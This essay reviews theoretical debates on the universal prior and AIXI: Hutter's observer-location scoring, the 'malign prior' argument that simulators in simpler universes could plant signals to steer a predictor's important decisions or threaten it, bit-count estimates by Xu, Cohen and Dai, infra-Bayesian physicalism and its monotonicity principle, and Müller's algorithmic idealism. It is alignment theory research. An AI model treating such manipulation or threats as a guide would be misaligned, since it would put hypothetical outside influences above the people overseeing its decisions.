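Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, argues that a theory of everything is incomplete until it includes the observer's location. He starts with how our picture of the world has grown. A young child takes itself to be the centre of the world, and later learns that it is one of billions of people, on one of eight planets, around one of a vast number of stars. The larger pictures predict more, but they don't explain why the observer is this person on this planet. Hutter thinks the better predictions were worth this loss up to modern cosmology, but are not if we continue to ever larger multiverses.

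His extreme case is the string 11011100101..., which we get by writing the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on in binary, one after another. A very short program prints it, and it contains every finite string, including a complete record of our universe if that record is finite. But it also contains everything we have seen followed by every possible continuation, so we can't use it to predict anything until we specify where in the string we are.

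Hutter therefore scores pairs of programs. The first, $q$, generates a universe from its laws and initial conditions. The second, $s$, takes that universe as input and extracts one observer's percepts. Among the pairs that reproduce all the percepts so far, we should choose the one with the smallest

$$\text{Length}(q)+\text{Length}(s)$$

and use it to predict the next percept. In AIXI's terms, $q$ is the physics program and $s$ is the read-out rule, so a lower score means a higher prior weight. (Hutter's observer only watches, so there is no splice rule.)

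He also estimates the lengths. A naive program for the standard model of particle physics plus gravity might take 20,000 bytes, and he conjectures the shortest version could be a tenth as long, or 16,000 bits. To locate a person, he sorts all the stars that have ever existed by creation date. There are about $3\times10^{22}$, so an index for the Sun takes 75 bits. Picking the Earth out of eight planets takes 3 bits, and picking one person out of 7 billion takes 33, for a total of 111 bits.

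These indices are only some of the bits needed, because a program must also recognise stars, planets and people in the raw physical state and turn somebody's nerve signals into a string of bits. The table assumes that these tasks take 2,000 bits and that the observer has received a megabyte of percepts. The lengths of the first two universe programs are also invented.

| Theory | Universe program | Locating and reading the observer | Total |
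|---|---|---|---|
| All binary numbers in a row | 100 bits | about 8,000,000 bits | about 8,000,100 bits |
| Every computable universe at once | 300 bits | 18,111 bits | 18,411 bits |
| Our physics | 16,000 bits | 2,111 bits | 18,111 bits |

In the first row, the address of a typical string is about as long as the string itself, so the complete theory is the longest even though its universe program is the shortest. The program in the second row runs all other programs in turn. To find our universe in its output, we still have to specify the program for our physics, so this theory is always slightly longer than the one in the third row.

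A longer read-out rule can be worthwhile if it makes the rest of the theory shorter. A Sun-centred model of the planets needs a change of coordinates to recover what an astronomer on Earth sees, and Hutter prefers this model if it shortens the rest of the theory by more than the change of coordinates adds. The 111 bits needed to specify a person's place in a huge universe are few by the same standard. But a hypothesis doesn't score better just because it describes the world we seem to live in. Another universe can score better if our percepts occur somewhere in it that takes few bits to find.

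### A signal that is easier to find than a camera

In a 2016 blog post, Christiano argued that intelligent beings in other universes could arrange this, and that the universal prior may therefore be "malign". The argument depends on the prior not penalising running time. A short program can simulate a universe with simple laws for as long as it takes life to evolve there and spread.

Christiano gave a more concrete version of the story in the comments on Michael Cohen's *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* (2021). The inhabitants discover that a Turing machine with 22 states might describe their entire physics. They conclude that any civilisation that predicts with a universal prior gives their universe some weight. They work out which civilisations do this and what data those civilisations use, then copy some of that data into their own world, in places where a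 short read-out rule would find it. A program consisting of their physics and that rule then correctly predicts another civilisation's percepts, until the inhabitants change the copied data to influence an important decision.

The usual competitor is a program that simulates our physics and reads a camera. Christiano notes that such a program might have to follow a piece of a hard drive as it moves through space and decode its magnetisation. The inhabitants can instead build a signal designed to be read, such as star-sized clumps of matter or bursts of photons with unprecedented energy. Their signal is harder to find in that they act later in history than the camera's makers, in a world with more going on. He thinks this disadvantage is small in comparison.

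Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, restates the argument with an example about predicting what a person types next. A program could simulate the person's surroundings, the whole Earth, or the whole universe from its beginning. It could also simulate a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. Xu estimates the length of a program for such a universe from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on.

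| Part of the program | Xu's estimate |
|---|---|
| Rules of the Game of Life | 6 bytes |
| A starting pattern, 8 cells by 8, from which intelligent life evolves | 8 bytes |
| A rule that reads one cell at very long intervals | 2 bytes |
| Total | 16 bytes, or 128 bits |

Since these figures are guesses, Xu gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. He compares this with the information that somebody is using a particular version of the universal prior to make an important decision, which he puts at a million bytes or more. The comparison is misleading, partly because a large amount of data doesn't imply a long program. By Hutter's estimates, a program of about 18,000 bits can produce a megabyte of percepts. Also, the 128 bits specify only a universe whose inhabitants might send something, while a hypothesis about our percepts must also specify that the inhabitants send those percepts.

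The inhabitants can reduce that second penalty by choosing their targets selectively, an effect Xu calls the anthropic update. They ignore civilisations whose reference machine gives their universe little weight, which leaves perhaps one in a million to one in a billion. They also ignore unimportant decisions, which leaves perhaps one in a thousand of the remaining targets. Each target left then gets a share of their output $10^9$ to $10^{12}$ times larger, which reduces the penalty by about 30 to 40 bits.

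Xu also answers the objection that a predictor that turns malign must be longer than one that doesn't. The program for the simple universe needs no code for the change, because the people in that universe decide when to alter the signal. Similarly, the read-out rule that waits for the processor needs no code for the anvil.

### Counting the steps

An honest program could also be selective, searching all possible worlds for important predictions and outputting the data behind them unaltered. Both programs would then need the same number of bits to pick our data out of all the important data, so those bits cancel in the comparison. Cohen estimated the remaining contributions to program length. For each, he gave a range that he thought had an even chance of containing the answer he would reach after an hour's work.

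| Step | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Beings with goals evolve | 18 bits | 10–50 |
| The program has not started its output before they can act | 18 bits | 10–30 |
| They guess correctly how to control the output | 40 bits | 18–150 |
| They decide to send data from important predictions | 15 bits | 8–35 |
| They later change the signal | 5 bits | 1–12 |
| Total for the manipulated program | 96 bits | |
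| The honest program's search for important predictions | 30 bits | 18–100 |

With a lead of 66 bits, the honest program would outweigh the manipulated one by about $10^{20}$ to 1. Christiano replied that a single search could replace the first three steps. The program would search possible worlds for patterns that somebody could have built to be found, which he thought simpler than searching for important predictions. Cohen agreed that this would save a lot, and guessed that the two searches were within 8 to 15 bits of each other. If the last two steps still take 20 bits, the honest program's lead shrinks to between 5 and 35 bits. Christiano thought 20 bits too many, since that would mean only one civilisation in a million attempts the manipulation, and he expected the new search to remove some of them. Which program outweighs the other therefore depends on a few dozen bits that nobody can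 measure.

Cohen's deeper objection was that the inhabitants can't learn how their world produces output. He pictured the world on a Turing machine's work tapes, with the machine writing the percepts on a separate tape that never affects the world. If there are 80 output instructions, each of which can write 0, write 1 or do nothing, there are $3^{80}$ possible rules, and specifying one takes 127 bits. No experiment could tell the inhabitants which rule is correct. Christiano answered that a rule that reads a camera takes many more instructions than these simple rules. The inhabitants only have to control the output of some rule that is more probable than the camera's, and they can prepare signals for many rules at once. He seems right, since only the ratio between the two programs' probabilities matters. But the inhabitants could never find out whether their signal had arrived, so they may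 not think it worth sending.

The debate under nostalgebraist's *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) raises the related doubt that the manipulation is possible only if understanding the universal prior well enough to control it takes less computing power than using it. A reply in the same thread says such gaps are very common, because different algorithms can solve the same problem with very different efficiency.

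### A trillion copies of one planet

In January 2025, Wyeth rejected Christiano's argument, partly because nobody had proved it and partly because a simulation seemed to add a layer to the physics AIXI would infer anyway. Dai replied with a case in which the extra layer costs almost nothing. Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) quotes the reply in full. Predictoria is the world in which somebody uses the universal prior, and Adversaria is the world that tries to influence it. Dai supposes that both have the same laws $P$ and differ only in their initial conditions, $I_P$ and $I_A$. The two programs then have the lengths

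$$\text{real planet:}\quad K(P)+K(I_P\mid P)+K(\text{pointer to the planet})$$

$$\text{simulated planet:}\quad K(P)+K(I_A\mid P)+K(\text{pointer to the simulation})$$

The program needs no separate description of the simulators and their technology, because they arise when it runs the laws forward from $I_A$. If the other terms are also similar, one simulation has about as much weight as the real planet. A civilisation that has colonised its universe could run a trillion simulations, and Dai concludes that together they outweigh the real planet. He assumes that civilisations like ours fairly often go on to run such simulations.

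Whether the number of simulations matters depends on how the pointer works. Suppose a pointer gives coordinates and takes 800 bits in either universe. The real planet then contributes $2^{-800}$, and $2^{40}$ simulations (about a trillion) together contribute $2^{-760}$, so their weight is proportional to their number. Now suppose 700 bits of code can define "a simulation of this planet", and another 40 bits give its number in a list. Each simulation contributes $2^{-740}$, and together they contribute $2^{-700}$, the same as a single simulation that needed no number. Wyeth had this second kind of pointer in mind, or something like it, when he commented that a trillion simulations certainly don't have a trillion times the weight of one. The prior includes both kinds of program, so the number of simulations matters only while coordinates are the shorter way to specify one.

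Dai also explains why normal observations might not count against simulation hypotheses. When a simulation departs from ordinary physics and AIXI sees nothing unusual, the program for that simulation loses all its weight. If the simulators ran 1,000 copies of the planet and interfered with ten new ones each year, none would fit AIXI's percepts after a century. But they could stop each copy some time after interfering with it and use the freed computers to duplicate an untouched copy. There would then always be 1,000 simulations that matched the real planet's history so far, and some would be about to depart from it.

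A restart can't add weight, because AIXI's prior already contains a program for every copy that will ever run. (Such a program could produce the percepts from before the restart by reading the untouched copy first.) But these later copies make the decline much slower. If the simulators continue for a million years, they run about ten million copies, and a year without visible interference eliminates only ten. If all the pointers are equally long, the combined weight falls by one part in a million in the first year, compared with one part in a hundred without restarts. Dai is therefore right that the weight can stay nearly level for a long time. It can't stay level forever, because the weights of all the copies have a finite sum and each copy that interferes is eventually eliminated.

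Wyeth reaches a similar conclusion from the dates of the interventions. He argues that pivotal moments have short descriptions, so they must become rare. An agent in Predictoria should eventually learn that nobody will intervene, but the complexity of a date grows so slowly that the agent might worry for many years, especially around important decisions.

### Why Wyeth changed his mind

Wyeth had assumed that the universal prior's probabilities track reality. On that assumption, if the prior gave serious weight to a simulation, we should too, and there would be no attack. David Matolcsi's *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) likewise maintains that the argument doesn't depend on the Solomonoff prior and can be replaced by a more general argument.

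Conversations at a conference on agent foundations, particularly with the researcher Sam Eisenstat, convinced Wyeth that the universal prior does have a flaw of its own. It doesn't include our knowledge that anything making inferences about our universe is part of the universe. Under this prior, the percepts could just as well come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, so specifying that they come from a robot's sensors or a brain takes extra bits. (Avoiding this penalty is one motive for infra-Bayesian physicalism, a different kind of prior.) The Adversaria hypothesis needs few extra bits for most of that information, because Adversaria's inhabitants want to influence only worlds with decision-makers in them. The question is then whether a pointer to one particular thinker in our world takes more bits than the laws of Adversaria. Wyeth isn't sure, but argues that it can't take many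 more. Intelligent life fills Adversaria, so intelligence should be easy to describe given its laws, and that description makes the pointer short.

Wyeth compares this to an argument that a mind-body dualist should believe in God. The dualist is surprised to be a thinking being rather than a rock, and explains it by a creator who takes an interest in thinking beings. Wyeth had expected Solomonoff's method to reject such reasoning on grounds of simplicity. He now thinks it gives the argument more weight than we would, because it assigns a low probability to running inside a robot.

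Wyeth now thinks the malign prior argument has no obvious logical flaw, though he guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice. For the prior to be malign, Adversaria, the simulators' universe, has to be simple, and life has to evolve there fairly soon, since specifying a very late time may take many bits. Its inhabitants need enormous computing power and a strong wish to influence other mathematically possible worlds, a wish Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake. They may also have to coordinate with rival simulators who want different things, and none of them can compute the prior they are trying to influence. Our own world must be computable and preferably simple, and the agent in it must be able to work out what the simulators want. One commenter expected any attempt at a formal proof to fail on one of these points.

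The same commenter was reassured by the bound on the total error of Solomonoff's method. Another replied that a manipulated program that predicts correctly for years and goes wrong once stays well within the bound. This is a good answer, since the bound allows thousands of errors if the true program has 18,111 bits.

### Whether some places are likelier than others

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that an observer is more likely to be in a place that is simpler to specify. Suppose a million identical men are in numbered rooms, and the read-out rule identifies each man by his room number in binary. Room 1 needs one digit and room 1,000,000 needs twenty. By that reasoning, a man who can't see his number should think he is about 500,000 times as likely to be in room 1 as in room 1,000,000. Carlsmith finds this absurd, since the men are equally real and nothing about their minds depends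 on the numbers.

He also turns it into a bet. On the machine he uses, each extra digit divides the weight by three, so someone who wakes once in room 1 and once in room 2, with no memory of the other waking, is 75% sure each time of being in room 1. They expect to gain $5 from a bet that pays $30 in room 1 and costs $70 in room 2, so they accept it both times and lose $40 in total.

Carlsmith acknowledges that unequal weights have one advantage if there are infinitely many identical men, because giving each the same positive probability would make the total infinite. But he sees no way to find out which read-out rule is the shortest, and he calls estimates of what the prior implies wild guesses. He also doubts that the shortest programs divide neatly into a world and a rule for reading it.

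The objection to unequal weights is a reason not to use the universal prior to judge where we are. It doesn't change what AIXI would believe, because some program has to extract the percepts and that program's length determines its weight. The objection about guesswork also applies to AIXI, and it weakens Cohen's 96 bits and Xu's 128 equally.

### Simulators made of matter

Every simulator in these arguments is a physical being in a physical universe. In Dai's version, the simulation is a full-scale reconstruction with hidden nanobots, so the agent's body is made of matter and an anvil would crush it. In Christiano's version, the percepts come from photons or clumps of matter that the universe's inhabitants have arranged, and the body that appears in them may exist only in a calculation. If the simulators' programs outweigh the ordinary one, AIXI stops believing that its body is where it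 seems to be, but it still believes in matter. Until the simulators interfere, both kinds of program predict the same percepts, so observation doesn't change their relative odds.

The simulators also need a way to respond to AIXI's actions. Christiano's argument is about prediction, and a predictor only has to receive the right data. But if the simulators write out a sequence computed in advance, their program is an action-independent hypothesis and has no influence on AIXI's choices. To influence AIXI, they need a splice rule that puts its actions where they can read them. This takes additional bits, although they could try to make the input easy to specify, as they do with the output.

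If the simulators can respond, threats may work better than promises. Wyeth notes in the comments that AIXI learns something when it does what the simulators want and the promised reward doesn't arrive, but it may never take the action that a threat concerns. Suppose AIXI has 100 steps left and earns 0.5 per step, and a new policy would earn 0.6. It gives 20% weight to the hypothesis that simulators would end all its rewards if it switched. Its expected total reward is then $0.8\times60=48$ if it switches and 50 if it stays, so it stays and never finds out whether the simulators exist.

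## A prior built from physicalist hypotheses

Simulator hypotheses can outweigh hypotheses about the ordinary world in AIXI's prior only because every physical hypothesis needs a read-out rule, and a rule that finds a camera or a brain is long. In 2021 Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Alexander Appel proposed infra-Bayesian physicalism, a framework without read-out rules. Its hypotheses describe a universe and how the results of computations appear in it. The framework excludes dualist hypotheses in AIXI's form, which take actions as input and return percepts. The agent locates itself in a universe by finding where that universe runs the agent's source code.

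### Why Kosoy thinks AIXI under-weights the real world

AIXI favours short programs because simple laws explain so much. But in Daniel Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy points out that the simple laws of physics describe quantum fields, not what an eye sees when the head turns. Kosoy and Appel think the read-out rule that gets from the fields to what the eye sees is probably longer than the laws. Like Wyeth, they also object that AIXI's prior makes a robot's sensors no more likely to be the source of percepts than a clump of dust.

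A thousand extra bits add at most about a thousand mistakes for a predictor, but Kosoy and Appel answer that an agent that has to act may learn much more slowly. If a door opens only for the right password of 20 binary digits, the password adds 20 bits to a hypothesis, but finding it can take a million attempts. Learning time can therefore grow exponentially with length, though nearly every percept carries evidence about a read-out rule, which is not true of a password. Their better answer is that the last few rivals to the true hypothesis may differ from it only rarely, when a mistake would have serious consequences.

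Another complaint is that AIXI's prior gives too much weight to hypotheses in which physics changes when someone throws a towel over the agent's camera. "Every pixel is black" is a short description of a percept, so it takes little extra code to add an exception to physics that begins at that moment, such as a change in the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism. As with any late exception to a law, nothing AIXI sees before the towel lands counts against it. Describing the same event in physical terms is much more complicated, because the law would have to single out one camera among all the matter in the universe. Marcus Ogren (2025), in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, calls this the problem of privilege and gives it as the main reason for developing the framework.

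Kosoy also objects that AIXI can't treat its own existence as evidence. We give the theory of evolution more credence because it explains why we are here. AIXI's hypotheses all presuppose an agent that sends actions and receives percepts, so none of them gains weight by explaining where the agent came from.

### Beliefs about physics and about computation

An infra-Bayesian agent has a set of probability distributions, where an ordinary Bayesian has only one. It does not rank the distributions, and it chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected result across the set. The set can express Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty without probabilities. Kosoy developed the theory for agents that cannot describe their whole world, a limit that applies to any agent that is part of its world.

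A physicalist hypothesis is a pair $(\Phi,\Theta)$. $\Phi$ is a set of physical states, each of which is a complete history of a universe, and every hypothesis may choose its own set. To define $\Theta$ we also need the set $\Gamma$ of computational universes. Each member of $\Gamma$ assigns an output to every program under consideration, so in one of them a program that multiplies 7 by 9 prints 63, and in another it prints 16. $\Theta$ is an infra-Bayesian belief about both at once, i.e. a set of distributions over pairs $(\gamma,\phi)$ of a computational universe and a physical state. (For technical reasons the probabilities in a distribution may add up to less than 1, and the set has to be closed, convex, and include every distribution that is smaller everywhere than one of its members.)

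The important part of a hypothesis is the connection between $\gamma$ and $\phi$. When a laptop runs a program, the number on the screen depends on the program's output. A hypothesis that describes the laptop correctly therefore allows only pairs of $\gamma$ and $\phi$ in which the number matches the output.

### A universe with two programs

Suppose a universe contains one robot in one room, and the robot raises either its left or its right arm. We consider two programs. "Red" is the robot's source code run on a view of a red room, and "Green" is the same code run on a view of a green room. Each outputs "left" or "right". The robot is in fact in a red room, so the hypothesis allows four combinations, to which it assigns no probabilities:

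| Computational universe | Output of Red | Output of Green | Arm that goes up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | left | left |
| 2 | left | right | left |
| 3 | right | left | right |
| 4 | right | right | right |

Suppose the left arm goes up. Only computational universes 1 and 2 fit this physical state. Red has the same output in both, so the state of the world determines Red's output, and we say that the universe runs Red. Green's output differs between them, so nothing in the world depends on it, and the universe need not run Green. A hypothesis can thus predict that the agent will see a red room without containing a rule for turning physics into percepts.

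If an anvil has crushed the robot's processor and the left arm hangs in the air whatever the code would have output, all four computational universes are consistent with what happened. The universe then need not run either program. The hypothesis does not have to stop making predictions or specify a percept after the agent's death, because physics already determines whether anything still depends on the agent's code.

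The bridge transform makes this procedure precise. It adds to each pair $(\gamma,\phi)$ a set $\alpha$ of computational universes, namely those that the physical world does not distinguish from $\gamma$. In the example, $\alpha$ can be $\{1,2\}$. A smaller set means that the world settles more outputs and so runs more computations. A distribution $\omega$ over triples $(\gamma,\alpha,\phi)$ belongs to the transform of $\Theta$ if $\gamma$ is always a member of $\alpha$ and if, for every function $s$ from $\Gamma$ to itself,

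$$\mathrm{pr}_{\Gamma\times\Phi}\;\chi_{\gamma\in\alpha}\;(s\times\mathrm{id})_*\,\omega\;\in\;\Theta$$

Read from right to left, the formula replaces each $\gamma$ with $s(\gamma)$, discards the triples in which the replacement is not in $\alpha$, and forgets $\alpha$. The result must be a belief that the hypothesis already allowed. We may therefore change the results of computations freely, as long as the changes are consistent with the facts that the physical world determines.

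The answer can also be a probability. Suppose the motors are unreliable, so that the left arm goes up 90% of the time if Red outputs "left" and 30% of the time if it outputs "right". The two distributions overlap by $0.3+0.1=0.4$, so the transform implies that the universe runs Red with a probability of at least 0.6.

A single probability distribution over $\Gamma$ would not be enough. Kosoy explains that the transform would count nearly every program as running, because it can recognise that a program is not running only if the program's output is left open. A single distribution would also lead to bad choices. If a hypothesis were certain that Red outputs "left", supposing that Red outputs "right" would leave zero probability and therefore zero expected loss, so "right" would look perfect.

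### How the agent chooses

The agent needs its own source code, which a program can obtain because it is possible to write programs that print their own text. It evaluates a policy $\pi$ by supposing that its code outputs what $\pi$ prescribes. If hypothesis $i$ has prior probability $\zeta_i$ and $L$ is a loss that depends on which computations run and what they output, the agent minimises

$$L(\pi)\;=\;\sum_i \zeta_i\,\max_{\omega}\;\mathbf{E}_{\omega}[L]$$

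where the maximum is over the members of hypothesis $i$'s bridge transform that are consistent with $\pi$. The agent is thus pessimistic within each hypothesis, but it still weighs the hypotheses by prior probability.

Kosoy and Appel also require that the policy apply only to histories that the universe has run the agent through step by step, with the actions the agent would have taken. If somebody starts a copy with false memories, the agent treats what that copy does as an outside event. Without this condition, the agent could never trust its memory and so could never learn.

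Under this rule, hypotheses like Christiano's Model 2, which have no influence on AIXI, can guide the agent's choices. If the agent supposes that its code outputs "repair the pump", the machine repairs the pump in every universe that runs the code. Like joint AIXI, the agent can be sure that physics produces its behaviour and still have a reason to choose one action over another.

The agent fixes its whole policy in advance, so evidence matters through how much each hypothesis influences the agent's response to it. A hypothesis influences what the agent does when it sees a red room only to the extent that, under that hypothesis, the universe runs the agent on that observation. Suppose the probability of this is 1 in 1,000 under one hypothesis, and another hypothesis is 5 bits longer but makes it certain. The longer hypothesis starts with 1/32 of the shorter one's weight, but if the stakes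 are equal, it has about 31 times as much influence on what the agent does in the red room. A universe in which the agent never exists has no influence, however simple it is, so a theory that explains the agent's existence gains the advantage that Kosoy wanted for the theory of evolution.

Kosoy and Appel argue that the program that computes every possible universe will usually have little influence, even though it no longer needs a read-out rule, whose length was all that counted against it before. The program runs the agent on every input whatever the agent does, so hardly any loss depends on the agent's policy, although they admit that one can contrive losses for which this fails. The number of copies of the agent also makes no difference, so a trillion identical simulations in one universe count no more than one. Kosoy told Filan that the idea of counting copies breaks down once we ask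 whether a computer with thicker wires, or one that calculates every byte twice as a check, contains two copies of the agent's program.

### What is proved and what is argued

Kosoy and Appel prove that every hypothesis on finite sets has a bridge transform, and that we can recover the original belief by ignoring the added information about which computations run. They prove the overlap formula for a program with two outputs. They also prove that making a hypothesis more definite, or describing the physical state in more detail, never makes the transform less definite.

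Another of their theorems implies that the framework can represent a dualist world in translation. We can rewrite an ordinary agent's environment as a physicalist hypothesis by letting each "physical state" be a transcript of actions and percepts. If the agent's code runs nowhere else in that world, then under the transform, the universe runs the agent on exactly the histories that occur, and every policy has the same expected loss as before.

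The claims about weight have no such proofs. In 2021 Kosoy and Appel had not yet defined a simplicity prior over physicalist hypotheses, so their comparison of lengths and their claim that an agent will learn faster without read-out rules are both informal. They think simulators could still attack such an agent but would lose their overwhelming advantage. Kosoy told Filan that they had proved no bounds on loss, though she expected simple ones to hold. For example, she expected that if the agent could learn which universe it is in through an experiment that loses it nothing, it would do as well as if it had known from the start.

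Kosoy has also sketched a hypothesis for quantum mechanics in which every measurable quantity has a definite value. It assigns the usual probabilities to each quantity separately and leaves open the correlations between quantities. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* works through examples and theorems of this kind, but describes the framework as "still somewhat tentative". In 2026, researchers implemented an infra-Bayesian agent whose worst-case regret was lower than that of standard learning agents in an environment with Knightian uncertainty. This result is evidence about the worst-case rule, but not about the bridge transform or the prior.

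### An agent that can never want fewer computations

In the toy universe, where the left arm goes up, the transform allows $\alpha=\{1,2\}$, where only Red runs, but also $\{1\}$ and $\{2\}$, where Green runs too. In general, the agent can be certain that a program is running, but never that one is not. Kosoy's reason is that any description of the world might be too coarse. For example, quantum fields might have an unknown finer structure that is running Green.

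Because the agent assumes the worst, some of its preferences have no effect on its choices. Suppose the view of a green room is so unpleasant that running Green adds a loss of 10, and the robot in the red room can press a button that starts a second machine running Green but avoids a separate loss of 1. If it doesn't press the button, the worst case is that Green is running somewhere anyway, for a total loss of 11. If it presses, the loss is 10, so it presses. This is an instance of what Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle, which says that the agent always behaves as if running more computations were at least as good as running fewer.

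For an agent that cares only about its own experience, death is therefore the worst outcome, and an extra copy of itself can never make things worse. AIXI's attitude to death depends on whether its rewards are positive or negative, but this agent never prefers death to a miserable life, whatever scale is chosen.

*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* gives a blunter example of the objection, in which an agent can give a child an ice cream by creating a person and torturing them for a hundred years. The agent assumes that the unobserved parts of the universe, such as the insides of quarks, already contain countless copies of that torture and no copies of the ice cream. If each further copy of an experience matters less than the one before, one more torture adds almost nothing, and the agent accepts the offer. An ordinary Bayesian might also believe in a vast universe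 full of copies, but would have no reason to expect more copies of the torture than of the ice cream. The argument requires only that the badness of identical copies grows more slowly than their number, so it also applies to infra-Bayesian agents outside Kosoy's framework.

In the comments on that post, Kosoy wrote that the principle follows only if the agent's uncertainty allows anything to be simulated somewhere. Her framework assumes this because it makes hypotheses behave well when the description of physics becomes more detailed. She conjectures that an agent needs this property to learn. In 2021 she and Appel thought the most likely explanation for the conflict with human preferences was that humans are not perfect physicalists. They also considered that the formalism might be wrong, or that we should accept the consequences. The last option seems hard to defend, since almost everyone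 can describe a life that it would be better not to create.

### The non-monotonic version

Ogren published a version without the principle in April 2025 and credits Kosoy with the mathematics. This version replaces the original transform, now called liberal, with a conservative one. Of the cases the liberal transform allows, the conservative one keeps only those with the largest sets $\alpha$, in which the universe runs no more than it has to. It then adds what is needed to make the result a consistent belief. When the left arm goes up in the toy universe, only $\{1,2\}$ remains, so Green is not running. The loss is then 1 if the robot leaves the button alone and 10 if it presses it, so the robot leaves it alone.

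Ogren defines a computationalist hypothesis as a belief about $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ in which the true computational universe must be in $\alpha$, and any belief that allows a set $\alpha$ must also allow every member of that set to be the true universe. An agent therefore can't be sure that 7 × 9 is 63 unless something in the universe settles the answer, such as a working calculator or 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid. Ogren proves that the conservative transform always produces a computationalist hypothesis and can produce all of them, including those in which particular programs are not running.

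In exchange, the framework loses a property that Kosoy and Appel had proved, because more definite knowledge can now lead to a conclusion that a vaguer belief excluded. Take a universe with one possible physical state, and a program whose output could be 1 or 2. If the agent knows nothing, the conservative transform implies that the universe does not run the program. If the agent becomes certain that the output is 1, the transform implies that the universe does run it. Kosoy and Appel had noticed this option in 2021 and expected it to interfere with learning. Kosoy still thinks that an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that one isn't, which limits what anyone can prove about the new version. Ogren regards the missing theory of learning as the largest remaining gap.

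### Whether this answers the question of weight

Kosoy and Appel considered whether AIXI might simply discover physicalism as one of its own hypotheses. It would need a program that looks for the agent's source code in a simulated universe, and that program has to contain the code. For a machine with 5,000 bits of software, this can add up to about 5,000 bits. For AIXI itself the cost is infinite, since no finite program computes AIXI. (Kosoy later noticed a possible exception. If AIXI could use a computer powerful enough to run AIXI as a short program, it could refer to itself through that computer.)

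A physicalist prior likewise penalizes dualist hypotheses. To translate a dualist environment into a physicalist hypothesis, we have to state that the actions in the transcript are the outputs of the agent's code, which again takes up to about 5,000 bits. The towel exception needs a longer description for the same reason, because describing a law that depends on what this agent sees requires specifying the agent. Each prior therefore penalizes the other's hypotheses by roughly the length of the agent's code. Kosoy and Appel suggest that physicalism and dualism would start roughly level if a prior measured length on a machine that already had the code. We can't use percepts to choose between these priors when the translated hypotheses predict the same percepts, so to this extent the framework's answer is an assumption.

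The assumption has some justification as it applies to the read-out rule. It adds the knowledge that Wyeth found missing from the universal prior, that the reasoner is part of the universe, without assuming anything about which universe is real.

The framework does less to show that the agent is made of matter, because the bridge transform tests only whether the physical state depends on the code's output. Suppose a robot's skull is empty, and a law of nature moves its arm according to what the code would output. The transform counts this universe as running the agent, just as it would if the skull held a working processor. An embodied hypothesis can still outweigh this one, since the law has to contain the code and ordinary physics may not, but this depends on comparing program lengths, as under the joint prior. Kosoy has since renamed the framework "formal computational realism" and says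 it can be seen as a rejection of physicalism, because on this view a physical theory has no meaning without beliefs about computation.

A hypothesis of ordinary physics may also need extra bits to connect the agent's code to its circuits. It has to leave the code's output open and still determine how the circuits would differ for each output, and the equations of physics contain no reference to the code. *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* presents an argument that, on Solomonoff's measure, rules linking experience to computations are much more complex than rules linking it directly to physical states. Kosoy's transform keeps part of this complexity out of each hypothesis because the transform is a fixed part of the agent. How much complexity remains depends on how briefly a hypothesis can connect a processor's circuits to the program they run. If that takes as many bits as finding the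 processor's input wire, the physicalist prior has moved the complexity of the read-out rule without removing it.

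## A physical world against a sequence of experiences with no world behind it

Unlike Kosoy and Appel, who drop the read-out rule but keep the universe, the physicist Markus Müller does without a universe in *Law without law* (2017). His theory starts from an observer's state at one moment and has a single law, which gives the chance of each possible next state. It does not assume planets, bodies or physical laws. He later developed it as algorithmic idealism in *Algorithmic idealism* (2024) and an updated version, *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026). Among theories that use the same mathematics as AIXI, it is the most developed rival to a physical world.

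### An observer without surroundings

The updated version opens with a dying patient who has paid a company to scan their brain and run it in a simulated world. The patient asks whether they will really wake up there. The doctor, a former physicist, replies that there is a body now and a computer running a program later, and nothing else to be uncertain about. Müller thinks the question has an answer, but that it doesn't follow from facts about bodies and computers.

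In his simplest version, the bit model, an observer's state is a finite string of bits that encodes everything the observer perceives and remembers, consciously or not. Each step adds one bit. If the state is $x$, the chance that the next bit is $b$ is

$$P(b\mid x)\;=\;\frac{M(xb)}{M(x0)+M(x1)}$$

where $M$ is Solomonoff's mixture. The denominator is Solomonoff's normalisation, which makes the two chances add up to 1.

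Müller takes the formula to give the actual chances of each next state, though a predictor could use the same formula to express its beliefs about an unknown process. In his example, an insect crawling over the edge of a table has a high chance of passing into a state of falling, even though it has no beliefs about tables. The bit model does not represent actions separately, so its formula corresponds to AIXI's beliefs about percepts, not to its rule for choosing actions.

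### How a world appears

Müller's main theorem concerns any computable process $\mu$ that generates bits, with or without chance. If an observer's bits follow the law above, then

$$P\bigl\{\,P(b\mid x_{1:n})-\mu(b\mid x_{1:n})\to 0\ \text{ for } b=0,1\,\bigr\}\;\ge\;2^{-K(\mu)}$$

With probability at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$, the observer's chances will eventually match those of $\mu$. The proof reverses the usual use of Solomonoff induction. If $\mu$ generated the bits, the mixture's predictions would converge to those of $\mu$ on a set of sequences that has probability 1 under $\mu$. Because $\mu$ is one of the mixture's terms, the mixture gives that set a probability of at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$, and normalisation can only raise this.

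To see why Müller calls the result an emergent world, suppose $\mu$ is the stream of percepts that our physics would produce for one person. The shortest program for $\mu$ may then simulate a universe and use a read-out rule, which he calls a locator function, to extract that person's percepts. The observer can predict what comes next by pretending to be inside this universe, where a brick, for example, is a reliable sign of future pain. The computation also starts in a simple state and grows more complicated, which Müller compares to the Big Bang. But the universe plays no part in producing the percepts, and *Algorithmic Idealism* describes such computations as extremely convenient fictions.

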